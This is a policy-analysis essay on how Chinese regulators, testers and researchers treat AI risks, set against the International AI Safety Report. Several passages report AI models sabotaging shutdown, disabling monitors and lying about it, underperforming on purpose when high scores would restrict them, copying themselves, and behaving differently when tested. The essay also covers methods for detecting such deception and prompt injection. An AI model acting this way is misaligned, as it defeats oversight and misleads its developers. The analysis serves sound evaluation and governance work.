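The material on deception is more relevant to loss of control. Yao's team reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79% of test runs. That figure comes from tests in which the model was not told to allow the shutdown, while CAICT's figure of 7 in 100 comes from tests in which it was. The lower figure is therefore better evidence of disobedience, which is more worrying than sabotage by a model that had no such instruction.

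### From the 2025 action plan to the 2026 one

The Fudan report's subtitle describes it as observations since the *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which the World AI Conference released and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in July 2025. The report is therefore partly a review of an official programme's progress, and its emphasis on the AI divide is not independent of the government's.

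The plan has 13 points. The tenth is on safety and covers risk assessment, testing, emergency response, data security and the prevention of misuse. The twelfth calls for help with computing infrastructure, joint laboratories, training and datasets to "bridge the AI divide". Two other points promise support for developing countries. "Controllability" appears twice in the introduction, but the plan never mentions loss of control.

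The twelfth point's wording is better evidence of priority than its position. In that point, the plan calls on governments to put capacity building "high on the agenda of global AI governance", but it makes no similar request in the point on safety. China had already called for giving development and security equal weight before the plan, in its *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023.

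Ministers at the 2025 conference took the same position as the plan. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the event reports that Yin Hejun, the science minister, named technological monopolies and AI divides as major challenges, and that the official summary of the ministers' meeting did not emphasise safety. In the main forum, however, the computer scientist Zheng Nanning warned that AI that controls its own training could develop beyond human prediction and control. Zheng had briefed the party's Politburo on AI three months earlier, so senior leaders had access to this view even though their diplomacy focused on the divide.

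Concordia doubted that much would come of the plan, because the conference had issued it and no ministry had publicly taken responsibility for it. That changed on 17 July 2026, when the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, and other departments issued a follow-up plan covering eight areas. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) lists data, computing power and open-source development among these areas, and gives narrowing the global "intelligence divide" as an aim.

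### Falling behind as a security risk

In December 2024 the journal *Contemporary China and World* published an essay on AI by the office head of a national security research centre. The centre is part of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), where Li Yan works, and has close ties to the security authorities. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, the essay lists developing more slowly than other countries as one of the risks of AI, alongside deepfakes, cyberattacks and models that nobody can explain.

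The reasoning makes most sense if national security means a state's ability to protect itself. A country with weaker AI may have to depend on foreign models or be unable to stop an AI-driven cyberattack. On this view, a rule that slows developers down can make the country less secure, even if it makes their models safer.

The essay calls it untenable for China to develop AI first and regulate it later. It recommends early regulation, research on making models easier to understand, and measures against their use for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It lists slow development among the dangers but, as Concordia notes, does not explicitly discuss loss of control.

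The Fudan team applies similar reasoning to loss of control, in a dilemma it calls "waiting and missing out" (等待错失). Experts disagree on what would count as artificial general intelligence, so it might arrive before anyone recognises it, and governments would miss their chance to prevent a loss of control. But if governments wrongly think it has arrived and impose drastic rules, they could miss a strategic opportunity for economic growth. The team does not say which mistake would be worse.

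#### Ding Xuexiang's brakes

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, China's executive vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, gave the best-known answer to the worry about falling behind. China Daily (2025) reports that he was replying to questions from the forum's founder, Klaus Schwab. Ding compared AI to driving on an expressway. In the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's version, *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), a driver who is unsure of the brakes "would not feel safe to step on the gas pedal".

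In the analogy, good brakes let a driver go faster, so time spent on safety is part of development instead of a delay to it. Ding used the term "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people neglect, for disorderly competition between countries, so the analogy doesn't necessarily mean he was mainly worried about AI escaping human control. His answer also covered the divide, saying that technology must not become a game for "rich countries and rich people".

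Concordia thinks the term matters because top officials seldom use it for a specific risk, and earlier uses in finance coincided with government action. Ding also said that China would not take part in excessive international competition, which is in tension with the concern in the CICIR essay about being slower than others.

The brake analogy works less well for loss of control than for ordinary faults. A driver can test the brakes before joining the expressway, but TC260 has since warned that some models behave differently when they recognise a test. A developer might therefore not discover that a model's controls fail until the model is in use. The analogy also leaves open whether to build a system that nobody yet knows how to control. The headline of China Daily's 2026 interview with Zeng Yi on superintelligence, "Better slow than sorry", is one Chinese answer to that question.

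### How counting delay changes the ranking

If delay counts as a harm, a severe but uncertain risk has to outweigh a harm that planners consider certain. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this. Suppose a data leak would do 10 units of harm, and a filter would cut its probability from 50% to 20%. Suppose also that a catastrophic loss of control would do 1,000 units of harm and has a 2% probability. An off switch that works independently of the AI would cut that probability to 1.6%, and a year's pause in developing the most capable models would cut it to 1.5%.

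| Precaution | Expected harm prevented | Cost of delay | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter against data leaks | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Independent off switch | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| One-year pause | 5 | 10 | −5 |

The pause ranks first for the harm it prevents, but last once the harm from delay is counted, because the delay does more harm than the pause prevents. The harm prevented would equal the harm from delay only if the catastrophe caused 2,000 units of harm, or if the pause cut the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point.

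The off switch ranks first and the pause last, although both address loss of control. An author who opposes a pause may therefore still take the danger very seriously. Ding's brakes resemble the off switch because they reduce the danger without halting development.

The weakest assumption is that delay would certainly do harm. If there were only an even chance that the pause would do 10 units of harm, its expected harm would be 5 and it would break even. The Fudan report cites a Stanford University index that put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. China stayed this close despite years of American chip controls, which suggests that a short pause might harm it less than the CICIR essay implies, although someone who fears delay could argue that such a close race leaves no time to spare.

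The cost also depends on what other countries do. Suppose 8 of the 10 units of cost come from losing ground to rivals. If the rivals pause too, the cost falls to 2 and the pause has a net benefit of 3, the same as the off switch. A government that fears falling behind therefore has a reason to prefer international rules to restrictions at home, provided it believes other countries will follow those rules.

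### Diplomacy, industry and demand from poorer countries

Critics see the Chinese emphasis on shared development as a way to win influence and customers. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group, argues that when national development and safety conflict, people should "expect China first, not safety first". He notes that the State Council's 2017 AI plan put China's international standing first among the technology's benefits. He also quotes a claim from an expert commentary that the CAC's safety framework would win foreign trust and so help Chinese AI expand abroad. *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), from the American standards body ANSI, makes a milder claim, that the 2025 plan shows an ambition to shape global governance.

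Colville expects the conflict to be sharpest over open models. They are the cheapest way to spread AI to poorer countries, but people who want to misuse them can download them too. He thinks China has committed itself too firmly to open source to change course. Whatever the government's motives, using open models to narrow the divide conflicts with reducing frontier risks.

The Fudan report contains some evidence for his criticism. Yao's team calls open source a core advantage for Chinese companies expanding abroad. The report's examples of "international public goods" include cloud gaming and a drug-safety tool for the Chinese arm of AstraZeneca, neither of which does much for a country without computing power. Other examples fit the description better. Developers in Uganda used Alibaba's open model Qwen to build a model that covers 31 Ugandan languages, and seven countries have installed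 a Chinese early-warning system for dangerous weather.

The report prints a paragraph on American competition twice, with different wording. In one version, the United States forms "de-Sinicised" (去中国化) technology circles and blocks China's access to computing power. The other version calls the circles "autonomous" (自主化) and does not name China as the target. Someone probably toned the passage down for diplomatic reasons and forgot to delete the original.

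In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong Ting (2025) of Tsinghua University argues that every major power does something similar. Dong thinks the American focus on existential risk from frontier models makes American companies look essential to the solution, while Europe favours ethics because it has experience regulating data. China's description of AI safety as a "global public good" challenges Western dominance. A government can gain from describing a real problem. Dong does not dismiss the dangers and still wants technical research and emergency plans.

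Poorer countries raise the issue of the divide themselves, which answers the critics more directly. Yao's team cites the African Union's 2024 AI strategy, which puts development, fairness and technological sovereignty at the centre. It also cites Brazil's AI plan, which rejects "digital colonialism" and provides 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) over four years. The Chinese report has an interest in presenting these examples, but both documents come from the governments concerned. The team's third example, a United Nations resolution on capacity building that 143 countries supported, is weaker evidence because China proposed it.

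A country can want to narrow the divide without wanting to depend on China. Yao's team describes Malaysia as the first country in Southeast Asia to build its own complete AI system, but one of the companies involved uses Chinese chips and DeepSeek's models. The team's warning that early choices are expensive to reverse applies here too. The team proposes that Chinese projects should never require a partner to reject other countries' technology. This would leave Malaysia free to switch suppliers, but switching would be just as expensive.

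## What Chinese safety tests and rules cover

To launch an AI model legally in China, a company must first file it with the CAC. TC260's security standard for generative AI lists 31 risks the company must guard against, starting with breaches of "core socialist values". The rules contain no similar test for loss of control. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan says that Chinese frontier rules do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. ChinAI reports her view that the rules rely mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

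Chinese researchers do measure deception, self-replication and other signs of loss of control, but they do so in voluntary tests and academic studies.

### CAICT's safety benchmark

CAICT runs the AI Safety Benchmark with the AI Industry Alliance, which recruits participating companies. CAICT's January 2026 report says the benchmark covers content security, data security and technology ethics, and helps companies comply with the law. The benchmark's 2024 items on appetite for power and hostility to humanity presumably fell under ethics, the category in which TC260 also placed uncontrollable AI that year.

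Such test questions may not reveal much, because a chatbot asked whether it wants power has probably learned which answer people prefer. The foreign shutdown experiments that CAICT cites are more informative because they record what a model does when it has access to a computer.

In 2024, CAICT's first tests examined how well models resisted attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material a model reads. CAICT later reported that harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 tripled under such attacks. During 2025 it published results on only two subjects, invented facts and coding models. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report* notes that all 15 language models tested for invented facts produced them in more than 10% of cases. CAICT puts the rate above 30% for models that also handle images.

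CAICT expanded the benchmark on 10 February 2026. According to AI Safety in China, version 2.0 adds three subjects:

- frontier safety, which includes self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields;
- safety in particular settings, such as energy, finance and transport;
- the safety of agents and the platforms that run them.

This added loss of control to the framework of CAICT, one of China's most prominent state-backed testers, but it did not mean that CAICT had started testing for it. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 included coding models, AI smartphones, development platforms and the share of programming that AI can do by itself. They covered only some of the new subjects, and according to the newsletter, it was unclear when CAICT would test the rest and publish the results.

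Companies register for these tests, and CAICT issues certificates and publishes the results. A company therefore has good reason to enter a test it expects to pass and to avoid one that might show its model deceiving people. CAICT omits model names from most of its results, which makes companies more willing to take part but means customers cannot tell which models are weakest and avoid them.

The first results of 2026 were for agents that run on a user's own device. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. Developers may have prepared their models for content tests and paid less attention to how the models act. If so, a good content score is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

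### The test of 15 coding models

CAICT's most detailed published test is its July 2025 assessment of 15 open-source coding models (nine from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Zhipu's GLM series and two from DeepSeek). It tested for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and misuse, such as writing malware. The models had to turn written requests into code, rewrite existing code and explain code.

| Task | Result |
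|---|---|
| Written request to code | People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts |
| Written request to code | 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes |
| Written request to code, with advanced prompt attacks | Models refused less than 40% of the time |
| Rewriting code for a malicious purpose | Models resisted 53.7% of the time |
| Explaining code | Some errors, but less potential for misuse |

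Of 15 models, CAICT rated one as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT saw a danger of autonomous, large-scale cyberattacks. The models are more than a year old, so the results are a poor guide to current models.

Most of these figures measure how readily a model obeys users who want to misuse it. A model that did everything its user asked would get the worst possible score for misuse, although it would never resist shutdown. Training a model to refuse more often would improve its score but might not stop it from breaking its developer's rules to finish a task. The coding test is good evidence that CAICT takes a frontier risk seriously, but that risk is cyber misuse rather than loss of control.

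Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and two other Chinese institutions got less worrying results from a more realistic test, PACEbench. Models had to search several machines for uncertain targets, exploit several weaknesses together and get past real defences. Seven frontier models managed some simple attacks but did much worse on complex networks, and none got past defences such as a web application firewall. The researchers concluded in 2025 that current models were not yet a significant threat in real cyberattacks. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face has made that conclusion out of date, but their method is still useful for testing whether attack code works outside a simple exercise.

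### Compliance at home and frontier risks abroad

In its November 2025 report, CAICT found that Chinese and foreign benchmarks use similar methods, but that foreign tests tend to concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests concentrate on whether a model complies with domestic law, policy and values. CAICT is a state think tank that runs Chinese tests, so this is strong evidence of where official testing effort had gone.

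The January 2026 report fits this account. In it, CAICT presents its own benchmark as a test of content safety. For tests of whether a model has become capable enough to cause severe harm, it cites as examples the Frontier Model Forum, an association of American developers, and METR, an American evaluation group.

CAICT also recommends ways to catch a model that follows the rules on the surface but breaks them in substance:

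- confuse the model about whether it is in training, in a test or in real use, so that it can't save its good behaviour for the test;
- disguise a test of dangerous abilities as an ordinary task;
- monitor the model's written reasoning as well as its final answer.

CAICT credits these ideas entirely to foreign organisations, including Anthropic, Redwood Research, Apollo Research and OpenAI. CAICT therefore knew about the problem and possible tests for it a month before adding deception to its own benchmark.

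Its contrast between Chinese and foreign tests is less accurate for Chinese research institutes. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested more than twenty leading models and found widespread weaknesses, especially in AI for science, robots, social effects, risky behaviour by agents, and catastrophic and existential risks. Zeng Yi, who co-led the World Internet Conference report, is a co-author.

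### Shanghai AI Laboratory's red and yellow lines

The closest Chinese counterpart to the foreign tests is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI produced in 2025. According to AI45Lab's web page for the project, the framework divides risks into four domains by the source of the threat. The threat comes from a malicious outsider in misuse and from the model itself in loss of control.

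The technical report that accompanies the framework tests models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research and development, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. The last four are mainly about what a model does without a malicious user. Forbidden political content and ordinary data leaks are not among the seven areas.

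The researchers set two limits for each area. The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line marks a level of risk they consider intolerable.

| Zone | Position | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Deploy normally and keep monitoring |
| Yellow | Between the lines | Strengthen safeguards and restrict deployment |
| Red | Beyond the red line | Suspend development, deployment or both |

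In the first round, all the recent frontier models tested fell in the green and yellow zones. For version 1.5, in February 2026, Liu and colleagues updated the work on cyberattacks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, and added measures for reducing the risks. They follow the "AI-45° Law", named after the line on a graph where safety and capability rise at the same rate. It resembles the official formula of balancing development and security, except that a red result would halt development. The red line is only a recommendation, because the laboratory can't impose a halt on another developer.

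#### Testing for self-replication

*Dive into the Agent Matrix*, a separate study from Shanghai AI Laboratory, tests one part of loss of control by giving an agent a reason to copy itself while it does a job on a computer system. In one scenario, demand on the system suddenly rose, and a copy would help the agent monitor the load. In the other, the researchers cut the agent's own computing resources.

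The researchers then followed the agent through four stages: recognising that the situation called for action, forming the intention to copy itself, making a working copy and checking that the copy had achieved its purpose. Separating the stages helps because a model that tries to copy itself but fails needs different safeguards from one that could do so but never tries. AI Safety in China reports that more than half of the 21 models showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication".

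The researchers designed both scenarios to give the models a motive to copy themselves, so the results do not mean that half of all models would do so in ordinary use. An agent that starts a copy to handle extra work may also be acting as a good system administrator would. Copying becomes a control problem if the agent lacks permission or if people can no longer find and stop the copies.

### Concordia's risk monitor

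Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in November 2025. The platform tracks models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in four domains: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Its launch summary, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, describes the platform as the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks.

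The monitor uses existing benchmarks to give each model a capability score and a safety score. It also calculates a risk index so that Concordia can track changes over time. A model is on the "risk frontier" if no other model is both more capable and less safe. For example, a model that scores 70 on both measures would be off the frontier if another scored 80 for capability and 60 for safety.

Concordia found that most models on the frontier were reasoning models. They were much more capable than other models but about equally safe. This partly follows from how the frontier is defined, because the most capable model is always on it, however good its safeguards are. Being on the frontier is therefore a reason to examine a model more closely, but doesn't prove that it is dangerous.

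#### How the monitor measures loss of control

In the 2025 report, Concordia treated dishonesty as an early sign of loss of control because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities, actions or intentions. Only four models scored above 80 on MASK, an honesty benchmark, and 30% scored below 50.

A model's honesty is relevant to the risk of loss of control but doesn't fully measure it. A chatbot that lies about its abilities may have no access to anything it could damage, while an agent could openly say that it was ignoring an order to stop. The choice of measure also affects which models look dangerous. Concordia's monitor rated the GPT and Claude families as consistently low-risk, including for loss of control, whereas CAICT's main examples of resistance to shutdown were OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. A model can do well on average and still behave alarmingly in a few extreme scenarios.

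Over the year to the third quarter of 2025, the highest risk index rose by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks. The loss-of-control index rose particularly sharply for Grok, xAI's model family. The percentages are changes in each domain's own index, so they do not show that loss of control had become the largest of the four risks.

The results for 2026 were worse. In its report on the first quarter, published on 29 May, Concordia found that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety had stagnated. According to AI Safety in China, Concordia reported on 12 August, after launching a new version of the platform, that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. The August finding covers risk indices in general, so it does not by itself show that loss of control was responsible.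 The new platform version also makes comparison with earlier reports less certain.

The first-quarter result fits what developers find easiest to do. They can reduce misuse by training a model to refuse more questions, and a tester can count the refusals. It is harder to train a model to be honest when deception would help it, and harder to check whether the training worked.

Concordia's work is good evidence that serious frontier testing exists in China, but not of how most Chinese testers divide their time.

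### The compulsory question bank

China's clearest testing duty is about content. TC260 worked on its security requirements for generative AI from at least February 2024. The CAC released the standard in March 2025, and it took effect on 1 November that year. It covers filtering training data, labelling data and testing answers.

Each company has to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and update them at least once a month. The questions have to cover every kind of output its service generates, in every language the service supports.

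Some of the 31 risks match those in foreign standards, but the China Media Project reports that the political ones come first. These include undermining national unity and social stability, promoting terrorism and extremism, and endangering national security. An earlier draft also mentioned long-term risks and weapons, but TC260 removed that wording.

Testers can interpret the political categories broadly. One set of sample questions, which a body involved in the drafting helped create, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible terrorism and extremism. It also includes questions about democratisation in Taiwan under the heading of national unity.

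Alex Colville of the China Media Project tried similar questions on three Chinese models. When he asked in English for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, models from Zhipu and DeepSeek gave none but included praise for the government's work to preserve minority cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 gave some, but added praise for official projects. Zhipu's model also answered that there was no such thing as a "democratization process" in Taiwan. He asked too few questions to show how often this happens, but the answers are what one would expect from companies that have to pass a political test.

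#### Why 2,000 questions suit content better

Suppose a chatbot answers all 2,000 questions acceptably, and the questions are a random sample of what users will ask. A common statistical rule estimates the highest plausible failure rate, with 95% confidence, by dividing 3 by the number of successful trials. Here that is 3 ÷ 2,000, or 0.15%. At that rate, the model would give about 1,500 forbidden answers in a million conversations.

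A regulator can accept a possible failure rate of 0.15% when the failure is a bad answer, because the company can block the answer, add a question to the bank next month and test again. That rate would be far too high if a single failure could let an agent escape its operators. To bring the possible rate down to one in a million, a tester would need three million trials without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as in use. A political question works reasonably well even if the chatbot recognises it as a test, since the regulator wants it to recognise and avoid such questions. But a shutdown test doesn't work if the model recognises it, however many trials are run, because the model may then behave differently than it would in use.

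### Emergency guidelines and the Cybersecurity Law

On 22 September 2025, the same month in which it added the prevention of loss of control to its framework's principles, TC260 issued guidelines for AI emergencies. The two documents have very different emphases. The guidelines cover three types of incident, and loss of control is not one of them:

- content security, which includes illegal information and AI that shares hacking techniques;
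- data security, such as leaks, tampering and poisoned training data;
- cyberattacks, such as tampering with a model or overloading a service.

Companies grade an incident by the importance of the affected service or data, the loss to business and the harm to society. The example for the highest of four levels is AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security. An example for the second level is a mass leak of sensitive personal data. These examples come closer to a ranking than anything in TC260's framework, because they put a content emergency above a data emergency. But the levels also depend on scale, so a small case of misinformation could rank below a large leak.

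The guidelines ask companies to set up response teams, run drills, monitor their models and send warnings automatically. After an incident, a company may have to suspend the service or retrain the model, and it has to report significant cases to the regulator. AI Safety in China points out that the same channels could help with frontier risks later.

If an agent broke into another company's servers, this would probably count as a cyberattack under the guidelines, whether a criminal had hijacked the agent or it had acted by itself. The agent's company would then report the damage and suspend the agent, which would work as long as the company could still stop it. The guidelines give no separate procedure for an agent that has copied itself elsewhere, where people would have lost control in the strict sense.

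China's revised Cybersecurity Law has higher legal status but requires even less of developers. Under Article 20, added on 28 October 2025, the state will support AI research and provide data and computing power. It will also improve ethical guidelines, strengthen risk monitoring and assessment, and encourage the use of AI in cybersecurity.

All of these are tasks for the state. The article is in a chapter on support and promotion, creates no new binding duties for AI developers and mentions no specific AI risk. It therefore makes the balance between development and security part of the law but does not specify what a developer must do when the two conflict. The absence of loss of control means little, because the article does not mention political content or AI-driven cyberattacks either.

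### Rules for agents in 2026

OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread rapidly in China, created the pressure for new rules in early 2026. On 5 February, the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that some versions had relatively high security risks. In mid-March, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make OpenClaw leak data. The team also listed risks from malicious plug-ins, known software weaknesses and the agent misunderstanding what the user wanted.

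A week later, the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" warning that OpenClaw could spread misinformation. TC260 then drafted a guide to using the agent safely, from installation to removal. According to AI Safety in China, OpenClaw made agent safety a prominent national concern.

Most of these warnings are about data leaks, outside attacks and false information. Misunderstood intentions come closest to misalignment, but an agent can misunderstand a request without hiding anything or resisting correction. OpenClaw therefore drew officials' attention to agents mainly through risks they already knew how to handle.

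The May 2026 instruction on agents, from the CAC and two other state bodies, is the closest so far to a duty on loss of control. It is less exact than the content standard. A regulator can easily check whether a company has 2,000 questions, but would find it harder to judge whether the company has sufficiently improved its ability to interrupt an agent. The mandatory national standard now being prepared could settle this by setting minimum requirements, such as how quickly an operator must be able to stop an agent and how often the company must test this.

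TC260 has also given frontier researchers more influence over its standards. On 20 March it set up a working group on AI safety led by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. Wei Kai of CAICT is one of the vice-chairs. At the first meeting, Zhou called for the group to anticipate frontier risks and for countries to explore recognising each other's test results.

TC260's priorities for 2026, published on 4 April, were more conventional: grading AI applications, companies' security capabilities, humanlike chat services, agents, guardrails, and data and personal information. Loss of control is not a separate item, though work on agents and guardrails could include it. The head of a laboratory that tests for self-replication is now in a position to add such tests, but nothing in the list suggests that he had done so.

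Legal scholars want to go further. In early 2026, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences group behind the model AI law outlined a fourth version that would require developers to monitor, assess and take technical measures against the risk of catastrophes caused by technical loss of control or by failures that spread between systems. The same duties would apply to agents. Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law called for safety standards, warnings and emergency procedures for extreme risks, which they say include loss of control as well as data security failures. Neither proposal is binding, but the two groups increasingly share authors and ideas, which could make it easier for lawmakers to adopt the proposals.

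### Why content rules came first

Colville argues that political control is the real first priority of Chinese AI safety. He was responding to Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who saw a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and foreign developers in the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Colville points out that ten of the 17 also contributed to the standard with the 31 risks, and he thinks the companies probably understand "AI safety and security" in their commitments the same way the standard does.

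The overlap is weaker evidence than he suggests, because a company has to help shape the rules that determine whether it can sell its product, whatever it believes about safety. The commitments also include research on frontier safety. But they are voluntary, while the content rules are mandatory, so a company with too few staff for both would probably comply with the content rules first.

Another explanation for the order of the rules is that officials regulated the harm they already knew. China had long controlled online content before chatbots appeared, and forbidden answers are easy to recognise. Tsinghua CISS found that loss of control still had no established Chinese definition in 2025, which makes it hard to set a pass mark. CAICT also says that methods for identifying AI risks are seriously inadequate, and that testers struggle to quantify even invented facts and bias.

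The difficulty of testing explains the lack of a loss-of-control test much better than the lack of a weapons test. A company can write 2,000 questions about dangerous biology or chemistry as easily as 2,000 about politics. Concordia's monitor already uses benchmarks of this kind, and in the 2025 report only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the harmful questions in one biological test. TC260 still left weapons misuse out of its emergency guidelines. The difficulty of testing doesn't explain that omission, though unfamiliarity may explain part of it, since no one has yet had to respond to a chatbot-assisted chemical attack.

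The difficulty of testing for loss of control has also become a weaker excuse for not requiring such tests. By 2025, researchers in Shanghai were testing for self-replication and deception, and CAICT knew of foreign methods for detecting models that behave well only when observed. These tests are imperfect, but regulators have already made another imperfect test, a bank of political questions, compulsory. They could at least require developers to run the loss-of-control tests and report the results, even if regulators set no pass mark.

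Colville is therefore right about the binding rules so far. Political content had a detailed standard, a filing system and monthly updates before any firm duty covered loss of control. Officials may still think loss of control is important, because they also moved quickly on agents once OpenClaw had made the risks familiar. The mandatory agent standard will be a fairer test of why loss of control came later. If TC260 includes shutdown and deception tests, the delay probably had much to do with unfamiliar harms and immature methods. That explanation will be much harder to defend if the standard covers only passwords, permissions and data leaks.

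## Comparison with the International AI Safety Report and other international syntheses

The International AI Safety Report, the best-known synthesis of evidence on AI risks, gives loss of control more pages than any other risk and has no section on political content, data security or the AI divide. The report does not rank risks, and several Chinese concerns are outside its scope, so its coverage does not show that foreign experts put loss of control first and Chinese experts put it lower.

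Governments asked for the International AI Safety Report series at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Yoshua Bengio chairs the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and more than 100 experts contributed to it. Its advisory panel has members nominated by 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, with one from each (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026).

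### Eight risks in three groups

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) group the risks by how the harm arises.

| Group | Risks with their own sections | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons | 26 |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable systems; loss of control | 13 |
| Systemic risks | Effects on jobs; effects on human autonomy | 12 |

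The groups resemble TC260's application, inherent and derivative classes, which also separate a technology's use from its faults and wider effects. The match is loose because TC260's inherent risks also include chip supply.

The International AI Safety Report lists loss of control sixth of eight risks, but the order does not indicate importance. Bengio and colleagues state that including a risk "does not necessarily imply a risk is likely, severe, or requires policy action". The report presents evidence on both cyberattacks and loss of control, for example, but does not advise governments which area of work to fund. CAICT gave loss of control a "medium-low" priority, and the international report cannot be used to confirm or contradict that ranking because it does not set priorities.

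### Loss of control as a malfunction

The International AI Safety Report uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This is much narrower than the meaning of 失控 ("loss of control") in many Chinese texts. The international report would classify an ordinary malfunction as a reliability problem, and TC260's "loss of control" over weapons knowledge as malicious use.

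The section also focuses on cases where an AI system actively undermines control. People might also lose control gradually by leaving more and more decisions to AI, and Bengio and colleagues cover some of those cases under the heading of human autonomy.

They identify three conditions that would make the severe scenarios possible:

- the AI system can undermine human control, for example by deceiving people, evading monitoring or copying itself;
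- it has a tendency to use those abilities harmfully;
- people deploy it where it has, or can get, the access it needs to do harm.

An AI agent that can rent cloud computers and move files has opportunities that a customer service chatbot lacks. TC260's grading system covers a model's ability and deployment, but none of its three factors covers how the model tends to behave. Two equally capable models doing the same work in the same hospitals would get the same grade, even if one was more likely to deceive its operators.

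Misalignment is the most common explanation of how a harmful tendency might arise. A developer may reward a poor substitute for the real goal, so that a model learns to convince people its answers are correct without giving correct answers more often. A model can also learn the wrong goal even when the developer rewards the right one. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old location.

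Loss of control does not require misalignment. Someone could tell a system to escape supervision, out of malice or because they believe AI should be free of human restrictions.

#### Evidence and disagreement

Most of the evidence comes from laboratory tests. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what they had done. Other models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after learning that high scores would restrict their deployment. OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that a task might be a test and considered sabotaging its own performance.

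The findings on self-replication are mixed. In at least one study, a model copied what it treated as its own code and weights to new servers. But models could not reliably complete other necessary steps, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. This is compatible with Shanghai AI Laboratory's results, because a model can try to copy itself without being able to keep running outside its developer's systems.

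Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. They used evidence published before December 2025, so their conclusion does not cover the agent incidents of mid-2026. Even the July intrusion at Hugging Face would meet their definition of loss of control only if regaining control of the agents had been impossible or extremely costly. But the intrusion does weaken their argument that models showed such behaviour only in basic forms in the laboratory.

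Experts disagree about what the evidence implies. Some consider human extinction plausible. Others expect that AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues call the likelihood uncertain and give no probability, whereas CAICT calls it low in the near term. Both accept that the harm could be extremely severe and that preparation may need to start early.

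The reports differ similarly on the downside of acting too soon. The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench ineffective measures, while those that wait may leave society exposed. In Fudan University's version, the downside of drastic early rules is a missed chance for economic growth. The international report also mentions lost benefits, for example if governments keep AI out of critical services, but gives them less emphasis.

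### Privacy and the research divide since 2025

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) had sections on privacy and a "global AI divide". The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) also had separate sections on privacy and the global AI research divide, and the section on the divide grew from about one page to four. The 2026 edition has no section on either topic.

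The 2026 edition also has no separate sections on bias, the environment, copyright or market concentration. After consultation, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", which arise in the most capable systems. They wanted the report to complement broader work, including that of a new United Nations scientific panel on AI. The narrower scope doesn't mean that they consider privacy less serious than they did in 2025.

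The 2026 edition keeps some material on the AI divide. It reports that more than half of working-age people use AI in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, compared with under 10% in many poorer economies. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, links AI safety in the Global South to inclusion and fair access to computing power and data. His view is close to China's position on the AI divide, but the foreword is a government statement, not a finding by the report's experts.

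The narrower scope also makes page counts a misleading measure of concern. Loss of control took up 10 of the 87 pages of risk sections in 2025 and 8 of 51 in 2026, so its share rose from about 11% to 16% although its section became shorter. This rise came entirely from the removal of other subjects. Among the seven subjects that appear in both editions, its share fell from 20% to 18%.

### Chinese participation

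China has taken part in both editions. It nominated Zeng Yi, who later co-led the World Internet Conference report, to the 2025 panel. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University were senior advisers in both years, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was in both writing groups. The Chinese developer Zhipu reviewed the 2025 edition, but no mainland Chinese company is listed among the industry reviewers for 2026.

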